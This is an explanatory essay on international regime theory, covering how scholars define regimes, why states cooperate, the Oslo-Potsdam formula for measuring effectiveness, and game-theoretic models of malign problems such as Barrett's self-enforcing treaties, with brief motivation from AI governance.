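# What makes international bodies effective at governing uncertain, high-stakes risks

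## International regimes and why states create them

An international regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states accept in one policy area, such as trade, whaling or nuclear weapons. Political scientists have studied regimes since the mid-1970s, and much of their work is on why some regimes change what governments do while others have little effect.

The usual comparison is between the ozone and climate agreements. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its amendments, states agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they mostly did. States have also negotiated over the climate since the early 1990s, producing a framework convention (1992), the Kyoto Protocol (1997) and the Paris Agreement (2015), but greenhouse gas emissions are still far above what the goals of those agreements call for. Both efforts produced treaties and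 involved largely the same governments, so neither a lack of treaties nor a general unwillingness to cooperate can explain the different results. The reasons for this difference matter again now that governments are setting up international bodies to deal with risks from artificial intelligence.

### What counts as a regime

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, whether written down or taken for granted, around which "actors' expectations converge" in one area of international politics. Most of the field starts from this definition. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour expressed as rights and obligations, and rules are specific instructions to do or not do something. Decision-making procedures are the practices by which the group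 makes and carries out its choices.

Trade after 1945 shows how a regime's principles, norms and rules relate to each other. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, trace the Western trade order to a principle called "embedded liberalism", roughly the belief that markets should be open but that governments may cushion their own societies against them. This principle led to a norm of reducing trade barriers on certain conditions. The norm is so general that it is often impossible to tell whether an act violates it. Compliance is much easier to check under a rule that sets targets and dates for tariff cuts in one industry.

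Krasner argues that a regime's identity depends on its principles and norms. States can change the rules and keep the same regime, but if they abandon the norms, they have a new regime or none. He distinguishes both kinds of change from weakening, using the example of the old regime that protects diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats and governments that bug embassies weaken it, but their secrecy suggests that they still accept the norm. Groups acting with the Iranian government's approval challenged the norm itself when they seized American diplomats.

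Most regimes contain a treaty, but a regime is broader than its treaty. The regime around the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also includes inspections, understandings among exporting countries about what they will not sell, and shared expectations about how states will treat a country that breaks the rules. An international organization differs from both a treaty and a regime because it has offices, staff and a budget, as does the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the nuclear inspections. An informal forum, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, lets leaders bargain without binding them to standing rules. *Theories of International Regimes* (Haggard and Simmons, 1987) cites the package of measures that the advanced industrial states adopted at their 1978 summit in Bonn as an example of cooperation without a regime.

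Scholars have used different tests for whether a regime exists. In the 1980s, some saw one wherever behaviour was regular. This is circular, because the analyst infers the regime from the behaviour and then uses the regime to explain the behaviour. Counting every signed text as a regime would include those that exist only on paper. Levy and colleagues avoid these problems by considering both how formal the rules are and how far states actually expect each other to follow them.

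- Formal rules with little shared expectation make a "dead letter" regime. The many truce agreements in Bosnia come close to this.
- Shared expectation with few formal rules makes a "tacit" regime, such as the superpowers' spheres of influence after the Second World War.
- Formal rules that states also expect each other to follow make a "classic" regime. The authors' examples are the trade regime and the ozone regime.

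They also give a workable test for whether behaviour fits the rules. It does if clear violations are the exception, the injured parties protest by appealing to the rules, and the violators do not deny that the rules apply. Haggard and Simmons rightly complain that the definition's terms overlap, with principles shading into norms and norms into rules, but this matters little to the question of effectiveness.

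### Why cooperation is hard without a world government

The basic difficulty, as Oye (1985) states in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, is that no international sovereign enforces agreements between states. A firm that breaks a contract can be taken to court, but the consequences for a state that breaks a treaty come mostly from other states.

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each state pursues only its own interests and happens to further everyone else's goals, leaving nothing to negotiate. Governments cooperate when their policies conflict, or might conflict, and they adjust them to each other. If none of them tries to adjust, the result is discord. Keohane points out that discord occurs even in trade among friendly countries, where every country stands to gain overall, because some industries lose and press their governments for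 protection.

Clashes differ in kind, though, and the difference matters a great deal for what a regime has to do.

In a coordination problem, states need to settle on compatible choices, and once they have, none gains by deviating. Radio is the standard example. If two neighbouring countries broadcast on the same frequency, listeners in both hear noise. If they broadcast on different frequencies, neither has a reason to switch. They may still fight over who gets the better frequency, and the stronger state may well win, but the agreement they reach needs little enforcement.

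In a collective-action problem, everybody would be better off if all restrained themselves, and everybody is tempted not to. The simplest model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with two players. As Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000), in *Integrating theories of international regimes*, set out its structure, each player most wants the other to cooperate alone, prefers joint cooperation to joint non-cooperation, and most fears cooperating alone. Take two states that pollute a shared sea, and score the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with state A's score first:

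| | B cuts pollution | B keeps polluting |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts pollution** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A keeps polluting** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B cuts pollution, state A gets 3 points by cutting and 4 by polluting. If B pollutes, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by polluting. A gets one point more by polluting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So if each state reasons correctly about its own interest, both pollute and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cutting. The outcome with 3 each is a collective optimum, meaning that neither state can gain more without the other losing.

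Signing an agreement to cut does not change these payoffs, but playing the game repeatedly can. Suppose the states play every year, each promises to stop cutting for good once it catches the other cheating, and each values next year's payoff at some fraction *d* of this year's. A state that keeps cutting gets 3 a year forever, while one that cheats gets 4 once and 2 a year after that. The states can sustain cooperation only if *d* is at least one half. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years instead of one, the cheat collects 4 twice, and the threshold rises to about 0.71. The preferences and the punishment are the same as before, so cooperation is harder only because each state sees less of what the other is doing.

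This is why collective-action problems call for more detailed rules and monitoring than coordination problems. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, quotes the political scientist Arthur Stein, who says the regime has to specify "what constitutes cooperation and what constitutes cheating." An agreement to give up something valuable usually needs inspectors, while a table of radio frequencies hardly needs them.

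### What a regime adds

In a 1982 article, Keohane used a result from economics to explain why states create regimes when they could simply make individual deals. Ronald Coase had shown that parties who harm one another can bargain their way to a collective optimum on their own if the law settles who is liable for what, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane reasoned that regimes can be useful only where at least one of these conditions fails, and that in world politics none of them holds.

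Regimes do least about the first, since they do not create liability that anyone can reliably enforce. Keohane compares them to contracts rather than to weak governments. Regimes help mainly with the other two.

For each separate deal, governments have to find the right counterparts, agree on an agenda and work out who speaks when. A regime settles much of this once. Keohane expects states to create one when negotiating deals separately would take more effort than setting up the regime and negotiating the same deals inside it. If a deal takes effort *a* from scratch and *b* inside the regime, and creating the regime takes *F*, then the regime is worth creating once the number of deals exceeds *F*/(*a* − *b*). An area with one isolated question therefore doesn't need a regime, but one with many connected questions, which Keohane calls high "issue density", probably does.

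By covering connected questions together, a regime also lets governments trade concessions across them. A government that would lose from cutting its industrial tariffs may agree to do so if others cut their agricultural tariffs in return. But Keohane thinks regimes may make it harder to trade a concession in one regime for a concession in another. Governments organize their ministries along the same lines as the regimes, so such a trade requires one ministry to take a loss for the benefit of another.

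States also create regimes to get better information about each other. A buyer who suspects that every used car on a lot is bad may buy nothing, even though some of the cars are fine. States hold back from good agreements for similar reasons. The other side may know more than they do, may sign with no intention of complying, or may sign in good faith and then find that it cannot deliver. The states most eager to join can be the worst partners. In a scheme for sharing research, for instance, weak states with much to gain and little to give have the strongest reason to join. Regimes reduce these fears through regular reporting, agreed definitions and officials who get to know their counterparts.

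Last, regimes create expectations. A state inside one will sometimes make a sacrifice to help another, without a specific promise of anything in return, because it expects similar treatment when it needs help itself. Without that expectation, every deal would have to benefit every important party immediately. Concern for reputation also encourages cooperation. Hasenclever and colleagues summarize the argument that a government known for opportunism will struggle to find partners later, and that states hesitate to wreck an institution that took them so much effort to build. Keohane (1984) concludes that regimes are easier to maintain than to create.

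Regimes are not good in themselves. A cartel, for example, is a regime that exists to benefit its members at the expense of outsiders. Regimes also have no force of their own. Keohane concedes that where a problem needs sanctions, member states have to supply the means, so the power of those states is still central.

### The realist objection

Realists explain international politics by the power and interests of states, and they think power accounts for the behaviour that others attribute to regimes. In the same 1982 journal issue as Krasner's definition, Susan Strange argued that the word "regime" obscures what drives behaviour. The arrangements that scholars call regimes are, in her words, "only too easily upset" when bargaining strength or perceived interests shift. Krasner reads Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist of the time, as holding a similar view, in which behaviour follows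 the distribution of power and a regime can be only a small step removed from it. On this view, states follow the rules because the rules require what powerful states already wanted. Mearsheimer (1994) renewed this criticism after the Cold War in *The False Promise of International Institutions*.

The other camp, later known as the institutionalists, accept much of this. Keohane also starts from self-interested states with no ruler above them, and he grants that powerful states shape the terms on which others choose. Krasner places most of the contributors to the 1982 issue in a middle position, which holds that regimes can matter where states acting separately would miss the best collective outcome, but cannot where each state cares only about doing better than its rival. That would explain why security has fewer regimes than trade.

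The two sides disagree about what happens when power shifts. If regimes only mirror power, they should change when it changes. Keohane objects that theories which tie strong regimes to a single dominant state fail to explain lags between changes in power and changes in regimes. Krasner's closing article in the 1982 issue, *Regimes and the limits of realism*, allows for such lags and adds that regimes may in turn affect the power and interests that produced them. Keohane and Martin (1995) ask Mearsheimer more bluntly why major states keep spending resources on institutions if institutions are insignificant. By their account, he blames the ideological blindness of American policymakers, which is a weak answer. The spending shows that governments find institutions useful, but it does not settle the matter, because a great power could find an institution useful for extending its own power.

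The realist objection remains valid on one point, which is that compliance alone is weak evidence that a regime changes what states do. States tend to sign agreements that suit them, so researchers have to show that they would have behaved differently without the regime.

### From why regimes form to whether they work

For a long time, few scholars studied the effects of international regimes. John Ruggie brought the concept of a regime into the study of international politics in 1975, and a 1982 special issue of *International Organization* gave the field its common definition. Over the next years, scholars mostly argued about why regimes arise and decay. Keohane explicitly left their effects to others. Haggard and Simmons reviewed a decade of work in 1987 and found that little of it addressed whether regimes matter.

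In 1995 Levy and colleagues reported that research was moving from how regimes form to what effects they have. Environmental agreements became a favourite subject. The early studies covered only one or a few cases, which made it hard to separate a regime's effect from other influences, so researchers began to code many regimes in a common format. This work fed into the databases behind the later statistical studies. Meanwhile, theorists had settled into three schools, which stressed interests, power and knowledge. Hasenclever and colleagues judged in 2000 that each school had considerable evidence behind it and that none had clearly won.

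One explanation of effectiveness draws on all three and considers the type of problem, the regime's problem-solving capacity and its authority. A problem is malign to the extent that states' interests conflict in a way that tempts each not to do what would benefit all, as with the two polluters. It is benign to the extent that they do not, as with radio frequencies once they have been shared out. It is uncertain to the extent that states lack agreed knowledge of its causes, size, timing or remedies. Problem-solving capacity consists of the regime's institutions, the distribution of power behind it, and the skill and energy of its leaders. Authority is the right that states grant a body to decide, inspect, judge or sanction in ways that bind them or carry weight with them. If the explanation is correct, even a weak regime should manage a benign problem that everyone understands, but only the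 strongest should be able to manage a malign problem that nobody understands well.

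## What it means for a regime to be effective

A regime is effective to the extent that it improves behaviour, or reduces the problem itself, compared with what would have happened without it. Anyone who wants to explain effectiveness therefore has to choose which improvement to measure and estimate what would have happened without the regime, which nobody can observe.

### Output, outcome and impact

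A regime's output is the rules it produces and the bodies and procedures that put them into practice. Its outcome is the resulting change in behaviour, and its impact is the change in the problem itself. In Europe, for example, sulphur dioxide from one country often caused acid rain in another. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985, an output, required its parties to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. If power stations then emitted less sulphur because of the protocol, that was an outcome. The impact would be healthier lakes and forests.

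*Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young, 2011) points out that good rules and better behaviour do not guarantee progress on the problem. Governments may ignore a rule, or they may follow one that does little good. Impact matters most in the end, but it is also the hardest to measure. The ozone layer recovers slowly after emissions stop, and much of the damage from greenhouse gases comes long after their release. *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes* (Sprinz and Helm, 1999) notes that Keohane and two co-authors wanted to know whether the environment was better because of an institution, but recommended studying the institution's political effects because environmental data were lacking.

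Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, use emissions as a compromise measure because they follow fairly directly from government decisions and are physically linked to the damage. This compromise works less well for problems where the physical link is in doubt.

### Compliance and depth

Compliance means that behaviour matches the rule, while effectiveness depends on whether the regime changes behaviour. If states agree to cut their pollution by 5% when they would have cut it by 10% anyway, they all comply, but the agreement changes nothing. A state that would otherwise have cut nothing might promise a 50% cut and manage 40%. It has broken its promise, even though the regime has changed its behaviour a great deal.

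Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use a story about school orchestras to illustrate the mistake of inferring a treaty's effectiveness from compliance. A school-board member counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts. She hears no more wrong notes in the district that has cut rehearsals than in the other, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras there may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to commit to, since they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. They think most treaties are shallow and that deeper ones would need more enforcement, which other scholars dispute.

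The European agreements on air pollution fit this suspicion. The experts whom Helm and Sprinz consulted estimated that sulphur emissions across the region would have fallen by 41% without the regime, more than the 30% cut required by the Helsinki Protocol. They expected a fall of less than 30% in only six countries (Britain, Ireland, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Yugoslavia), and all six stayed out of the protocol. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 only required its parties to keep their emissions of nitrogen oxides from exceeding 1987 levels by the end of 1994, although these emissions were estimated to fall by 11% without the regime.

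### The Oslo-Potsdam formula

In 1992 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal proposed comparing a regime's performance with two standards. One is what would have happened without the regime, which shows whether the regime matters. The other is the best that states could have achieved together, which shows how far they have solved the problem. Helm and Sprinz combined the two in what researchers now call the Oslo-Potsdam solution:

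E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

The effectiveness score, E, is the improvement the regime brought (AP − NR) divided by the improvement a perfect regime would have brought (CO − NR). AP is actual performance, CO is the collective optimum, and NR is the no-regime counterfactual, or what would have happened if states had not created the regime. A regime that changed nothing scores 0, and one that reached the optimum scores 1.

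Suppose a group of countries would have emitted 100 units of a pollutant without a regime, the optimum is 20, and they actually emit 60. The regime's effectiveness is then E = (60 − 100) / (20 − 100) = 0.5, so it has achieved half of the possible reduction.

Of these three numbers, only the 60 is a measurement, so the score can change even when the regime and the emissions stay the same. If the countries would have emitted 70 without the regime, the score falls to (60 − 70) / (20 − 70) = 0.2. If they would have emitted 100 but the optimum is 0, the score is (60 − 100) / (0 − 100) = 0.4.

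The score is especially sensitive to errors when the regime could have improved little. An error of one unit in AP changes the score by 1/(CO − NR), which is small in the example but large if CO and NR are close together. For nitrogen oxides in Bulgaria, Helm and Sprinz estimate a 21% cut without the regime and an optimal cut of 22%, so an error of one percentage point could move Bulgaria's score from one end of the scale to the other.

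To estimate NR for sulphur, research teams in ten countries interviewed officials, environmental campaigners and academics, and Helm and Sprinz averaged their answers with those of a long-standing expert on the regime. For nitrogen oxides they had only that one expert. They then calculated the optimum from the no-regime estimate. Without a regime, they assume, country *i* cuts its emissions until

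MC*ᵢ* = *tᵢᵢ* × MD*ᵢ*

where MC*ᵢ* is the cost of cutting one more tonne, *tᵢᵢ* is the share of the country's pollution that lands at home, and MD*ᵢ* is the damage there from one more tonne, as its government values it. In the optimum, the country also counts the damage abroad, so it goes on cutting until

MC*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *tᵢⱼ* × MD*ⱼ*

where the sum runs over all countries *j*, including itself. The no-regime estimate reveals how highly each government values avoiding damage, because it shows where that government would have stopped cutting. But the optimum also depends on how damage grows with pollution, and there were no reliable data on that. Helm and Sprinz assumed that it grows with the square of the pollution beyond what the land can absorb, and then checked what would happen if it grew in a straight line.

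| | Sulphur dioxide, 1980–1993 | Nitrogen oxides, 1987–1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut that the protocol required | 30% | none |
| Estimated cut without the regime | 41% | 11% |
| Actual cut | 49% | 14% |
| Optimal cut, damage grows with the square | 62% | 21% |
| Effectiveness score | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Optimal cut, damage grows in a straight line | 76% | 45% |
| Effectiveness score | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Helm and Sprinz conclude that the sulphur and nitrogen oxides agreements both had some effect but fell well short of the optimum. This seems reasonable for sulphur, but for nitrogen oxides the whole effect is a three-percentage-point gap between the actual cut and one expert's guess. One assumption about the shape of the damage curve also lowers the nitrogen score by about two-thirds.

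### The dispute over the formula

*Inferences and Indices* (Young 2001) criticized the Oslo-Potsdam formula, and *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal 2003) answered the criticisms point by point.

Helm and Sprinz treat the no-regime counterfactual as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no country can do better by changing only its own policy. Young objected that a game can have several such equilibria, and that game theory cannot then predict which of them would have come about. Hovi and colleagues concede this. Young also thought that a Nash equilibrium leaves no room for coordination, so using it as the counterfactual assumes the worst case and makes regimes look better than they are. Hovi and colleagues reply convincingly that cooperation can itself be a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game like that of the two polluters. The estimates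 also came from experts who knew how far governments had already cooperated before the regime.

Young's broader complaint was that population, economic growth and technology also drive pollution, and a model of bargaining governments leaves them out. Hovi and colleagues answer that every theory in political science leaves things out, and that Young offers nothing better. They add that a comparison can still be useful with a wrong counterfactual if the error is about the same on both sides. Suppose a new rule cuts the emissions in the example from 60 to 40. With NR at 100, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and with NR at 70 it rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Both values of NR give the right direction of change, but the size of the change differs. This defence is much weaker for comparisons between different regimes, because there is little reason to expect the same error in each.

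The optimum is also open to dispute because it depends on the standard chosen. An economist would stop cutting pollution when removing the next tonne would cost more than the harm it does, while others would cut it to the level nature can tolerate. The formula also ignores side effects and who bears the costs, so in Young's view a regime could score well and still do more harm than good overall. Hovi and colleagues accept that the choice of standard is a value judgement, but they reject using a treaty's own short-term targets, because scoring a regime against those would measure compliance again.

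Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal write in their second reply, *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003), that Young seems to consider the formula fundamentally flawed, whereas they consider it imperfect. They point out that most alternatives, such as tracing causes step by step through a single case, can show whether a regime made a difference but provide little evidence of whether it solved the problem. By 2011 Young called the formula conceptually attractive but hard to put into practice, which seems fair. Researchers have to state their assumptions to use it, but a single score without a range around it suggests far more precision than the estimates can support.

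### Rare catastrophes

Researchers can measure emissions, but they cannot directly observe the probability of nuclear war or a deadly pandemic. They therefore have to estimate even the actual performance of a regime meant to lower that probability.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year without a regime, and the regime halves it to 1%. If each year is independent, the chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is about 82% (0.99²⁰) if the regime works and about 67% (0.98²⁰) if it has no effect. Twenty such years are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the regime works. Someone who began 50% confident that it works should become about 55% confident. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take about 227 years without a catastrophe.

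A catastrophe would not settle the matter either, since exactly one in twenty years would favour the view that the regime does nothing by only about 1.6 to 1. A record without catastrophes is strong evidence that the regime is working only if the danger without it was very high. If the yearly risk without the regime were 20%, for instance, the chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would be only about 1%.

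The optimum is also unclear, because it need not be zero risk. Helm and Sprinz give the example of a worldwide asteroid defence, which most people would welcome in principle but seems prohibitively expensive.

Evaluators therefore look at things that happen more often. They can check behaviour, such as whether states have destroyed their weapons or report outbreaks promptly. This behaviour is an outcome, but evaluators need a theory of how it affects the risk, and the main danger may come from something the regime does not cover.

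Evaluators can also count detected violations, but inspectors who found ten could have caught a quarter of 40 or half of 20. When inspections improve, the count can rise even as actual violations fall.

Near misses, such as false missile alarms or laboratory accidents that infect nobody outside, are the events closest to the catastrophe itself. Suppose there are fifty of them for every catastrophe. Over twenty years one would expect about 20 near misses without the regime and 10 with it, and a count of exactly 10 would be more than 20 times as likely with the regime as without it. That is far stronger evidence than twenty years without a catastrophe. But it depends on near misses falling in proportion to the risk, and on governments reporting them as readily as before, when they often have reasons to hide them. Some catastrophes may also occur without any near misses.

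### Comparing regimes that face different problems

Regimes can also differ in their results because some address easier problems. In *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Mitchell (2006) argues that researchers have to account for "problem structure", which includes the incentives, capacities and information of the states involved and the norms they already hold.

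Adjusting for how hard a problem is does not fully isolate a regime's effect, because the problem also influences what kind of regime states create. Only a small number of factories made the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while millions of people could smuggle endangered species. Having so few producers made the ozone rules easier to enforce and also influenced which monitoring and enforcement rules states adopted. When a regime does well in such a case, it is hard to tell how much its design contributed. Some realists believe that the problem completely dictates the design, so the design has no effect of its own. Mitchell doubts this, since negotiators facing similar problems still have real choices.

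One proposal is to compare regimes whose problems are as similar as possible, such as those for tuna fishing on the high seas. States have made eight multilateral agreements on it, two of which never entered into force. The fish are related, and similar fleets supply the same world market. But the agreements use different rules, such as quotas, minimum fish sizes, closed seasons or areas, and limits on fishing effort. If one agreement works better than another, the similarities leave fewer explanations besides the rules, though researchers still have to check for differences in the number of fishing countries or in knowledge of the stock.

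Comparing similar problems also makes it easier to choose the right measure. After a ban on whaling, catches should fall and stay low. Under a successful fishing agreement, catches should fall while the stock recovers, then rise above what they would have been if overfishing had continued. If catches are rising after ten years, a whaling ban could therefore be failing, while a tuna agreement could be working.

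This approach is limited because six working agreements are a small sample, and lessons from tuna agreements may not apply to weapons agreements. Mitchell also admits that sorting problems by structure would be better than sorting them by subject, but there was no database of problem structures.

### Problems without a regime

Even a careful comparison of regimes covers only the problems for which states created one. *International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007) studies policy areas without a regime, which at the time included tactical nuclear weapons, small arms, deforestation and coral reefs. To exclude trivial cases like street litter, it counts an area as a nonregime only if states could gain from cooperating and at least one other condition favours a regime, such as pressure from campaigners.

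Governments never began formal negotiations on coral reefs. They had negotiated on forests since 1990 without agreeing on a binding convention. After the Second World War, they planned international rules against monopolies and cartels, dropped them when the US Congress rejected the charter containing them, and took up competition policy again in the 1990s.

Research on regimes has no control group unless it includes cases where no regime formed. Some scholars, for example, credit networks of scientific experts with a critical role in creating environmental regimes. Dimitrov and colleagues object that experts were also active on coral reefs, where no regime followed. They quote Underdal's warning that the whole field may be "biased in favor of positive findings".

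The same gap can distort estimates of effectiveness. Suppose states face ten problems and create regimes for only the six easier ones, and these regimes score 0.5 on average. If regimes for the other four would have scored 0.1, the average for all ten would be 0.34, but a researcher who studies only existing regimes will find 0.5. The size of this bias is unknown because regimes that don't exist can't be scored. The overestimate would be smaller, or could even become an underestimate, if states left some problems without a regime because they were minor or because each state could handle them alone.

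## What makes a problem malign

A problem is more malign the more individual countries gain by not helping to solve it, regardless of how dangerous it is. Tuna fishing threatens few people but is fairly malign, because each fishing country does better by catching more while the others hold back. An asteroid heading for Earth would threaten everybody, but the problem would be benign, because no government would gain by letting it hit.

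Underdal set out the distinction in the opening chapter of *Environmental regime effectiveness* (Miles and colleagues, 2002). He names three marks of a malign problem: incongruity, asymmetry and cumulative cleavages.

### Incongruity, asymmetry and cumulative cleavages

Incongruity means that a state's own balance of costs and benefits differs from the balance for everyone. A country that closes its coal plants pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries, as Energi og Klima's *Making an effective climate agreement* points out. A government can therefore calculate the national interest correctly and still allow more emissions than is good for the world. Similarly, a whaling fleet kept all the oil from an extra whale but bore only part of the loss as the stock shrank.

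Asymmetry means that states' interests are opposed. Countries around a polluted sea both cause the pollution and suffer from it, so each can offer to cut its own in return for cuts by the others. A country downstream on a polluted river cannot make that offer. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues conclude in *Intergovernmental Institutions* that negotiations are harder between upstream polluters and downstream victims than among states that are both polluters and victims. If a clean-up costs the upstream state 3 and is worth 5 to the downstream state, the two together would gain 2, but the upstream state has no reason to clean up unless somebody pays or forces it.

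Cleavages are cumulative when the same states win or lose on every issue. Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating over two rules. If A gains 3 from one rule and loses 2 from the other, and B the reverse, they can adopt both and gain 1 each. If A gains 3 from each rule and B loses 2 from each, adopting both means A gains 6 and B loses 4, so combining the rules doesn't help.

The International Whaling Commission has had this difficulty since it voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* (Andresen, 1993) lists small whales and dolphins, humane killing and hunting for scientific purposes among the issues the commission later discussed. Japan stood to lose from stricter rules on all of these, while countries without whalers would have given up nothing. The commission also discussed aboriginal whaling, where the division was less clear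 because the United States opposed commercial whaling but had native hunters in Alaska.

Researchers usually combine the three marks into one score. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) describes how coders rated each problem from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign), based on how the parties saw it. Mitchell objects that a single score shows how hard a problem is but doesn't help predict what kind of regime states will create. This matters because the marks call for different remedies. Incongruity calls for monitoring and some penalty for cheating. Asymmetry calls for payments or pressure, and cumulative cleavages call for adding another issue on which the losers can win.

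Andresen admits that it is "a fairly trivial assumption" that difficult problems make regimes less effective. The assumption becomes circular if researchers call a problem malign because its regime failed. They have to judge malignancy from what states stood to gain and lose beforehand. This is difficult when the coders work from case studies of how effective the regimes were, as in the project that Breitmeier and colleagues describe.

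### Ten states and a self-enforcing treaty

Incongruity can prevent cooperation even if states are identical and understand the problem perfectly. Suppose each of ten states can act at a cost of 3.5, and each action gives every state, including the one that acts, a benefit of 1. One action then brings a total benefit of 10 for a cost of 3.5. But the state that acts gets only 1 of that 10, and it benefits from the others' actions whether or not it acts, so acting always leaves it 2.5 worse off. Nobody therefore acts and everyone gets 0, although each state would gain 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 if all ten acted.

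In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett studied how many states would join a treaty in such a situation. Since nobody can enforce the treaty from outside, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In a simple version of his model, the members act only if acting together benefits them, and each of the *k* members then gets *k* − 3.5.

| Members | Each gets if all members act | A member that leaves gets | What happens |
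|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | The members do not act |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, because the other three stop | The treaty holds |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4, because the other four carry on | One leaves |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9, because the other nine carry on | One leaves |

A treaty with four members is stable because each one is needed. If one leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by acting, so they stop, and the state that left gets nothing. A fifth member does better by leaving, because the other four keep acting without it and it gets 4 outside the treaty instead of 1.5 inside.

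The treaty is better than nothing. The four members gain 0.5 each and the six outsiders gain 4 each, for a total of 26. But all ten states acting together would have gained 65, so the treaty scores 0.4 on the Oslo-Potsdam formula. Each outsider also gains eight times as much as each member, which gives states little incentive to go first.

The members of a ten-state treaty could deter each other from leaving by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone did, but only if everyone believed the threat. The threat is hard to believe because, if one state left, the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by carrying on and would get nothing by stopping. The repeated game between two polluters rests on the assumption that the injured state would carry out its threat and never cooperate again. Barrett doubts that a large group would punish itself so heavily when it could forgive the offender and go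 on.

The number of members in a stable treaty is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of acting divided by the benefit to one state. A higher cost makes the treaty larger but leaves less to gain.

| Cost of acting | Stable members | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all ten act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

In this model, nearly all countries join a treaty only when cooperation brings little net benefit. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that a treaty achieves much.

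Real states are less alike than these ten. If one of the ten got a benefit of 4 from each action, it would act alone, because the benefit would exceed the cost of 3.5. Young notes that a dominant state can help in this way when it values what a regime produces more than the cost of supplying it, but he finds that regimes can also succeed without a dominant state if a coalition of influential states leads.

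Now suppose somebody invents a substitute that cuts the cost of acting from 3.5 to 0.5. Each state now gains 0.5 from its own action, whatever the others do, so all ten act without a treaty and each gets 9.5. The problem has become benign because, although each state still ignores nine-tenths of the benefit it creates, this incongruity no longer changes anyone's decision. In this example, the problem is malign only if the cost is between 1 and 10, since below 1 every state acts anyway and above 10 the action isn't worth taking even for the group.

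### Total effort, the weakest link and the best effort

In the ten-state example, every action adds the same amount to the result, but many problems do not work like this. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett distinguishes goods that depend on the total effort of all states from those that depend on the weakest link or on the single best effort.

Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so each country can leave emissions cuts to others. Goods that depend on total effort produce the malign problem of the ten states.

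Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the virus could spread again from any country where it survived. Suppose each of the ten states gets 10 if all of them act and nothing otherwise, and acting still costs each state 3.5. Once nine have acted, the tenth gains 6.5 by acting, so it has no reason to free ride. But if a state doubts that the others will act, it will save its 3.5 by not acting, and the effort may then fail even though every state wanted it to succeed.

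Even willing states can fail. If each of the ten has an independent 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. When states are willing, a regime's main task is to reassure them and help the weakest. If one state can't contribute its 3.5, the other nine can cover it for about 0.39 each and still have a large net gain. A state that could contribute but refuses until the others offer it more is harder to deal with.

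Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, since one successful mission protects everybody and a second adds nothing. If the mission is worth 10 to each of ten states and costs 3.5, any of them would gain 6.5 by paying for it alone. Each may wait for another to go first, but they don't need a treaty that binds all ten. If the mission costs 35, no state will pay for it alone, although it is worth 100 to the group. The states then have to divide the bill, and each is again better off if the others pay.

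One policy area can contain more than one kind of good. In public health, developing a vaccine is closer to a best-effort good, while eradicating the disease depends on the weakest link.

### Rivalry over relative position

Rival states may care about who gains more, as well as about their own costs and benefits. Mitchell mentions conflicts over "relatively assessed goods", things whose value to a state depends on how much others have. Military power is the obvious example, because a state with fewer weapons than its rival may be in danger however many it has.

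Joseph Grieco, a realist, expressed this concern in a simple formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

*V* is what a state gets, *W* is what its rival gets, and *k* is how much the state cares about the gap. If *k* is 0, it cares only about its own payoff. Suppose an agreement would give state A 3 and state B 5, while both get 2 without it. With *k* at 1, A values the agreement at 3 − (5 − 3) = 1 and no agreement at 2, so it refuses, even though the agreement would raise its own payoff.

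The difficulty remains even when states gain equally from cooperation. In the game between the two polluters, a state that cheats gets 4 while the other gets 1. If *k* is 1, cheating is worth 7 to that state, because it also values its lead of 3, while the payoffs stay the same when both cut or both pollute. To sustain cooperation, the states must then value next year's payoff at 0.8 or more of this year's, up from 0.5. If they cared only about the gap between them, they would have no reason to cooperate, because the gap is zero whether both cut or both pollute.

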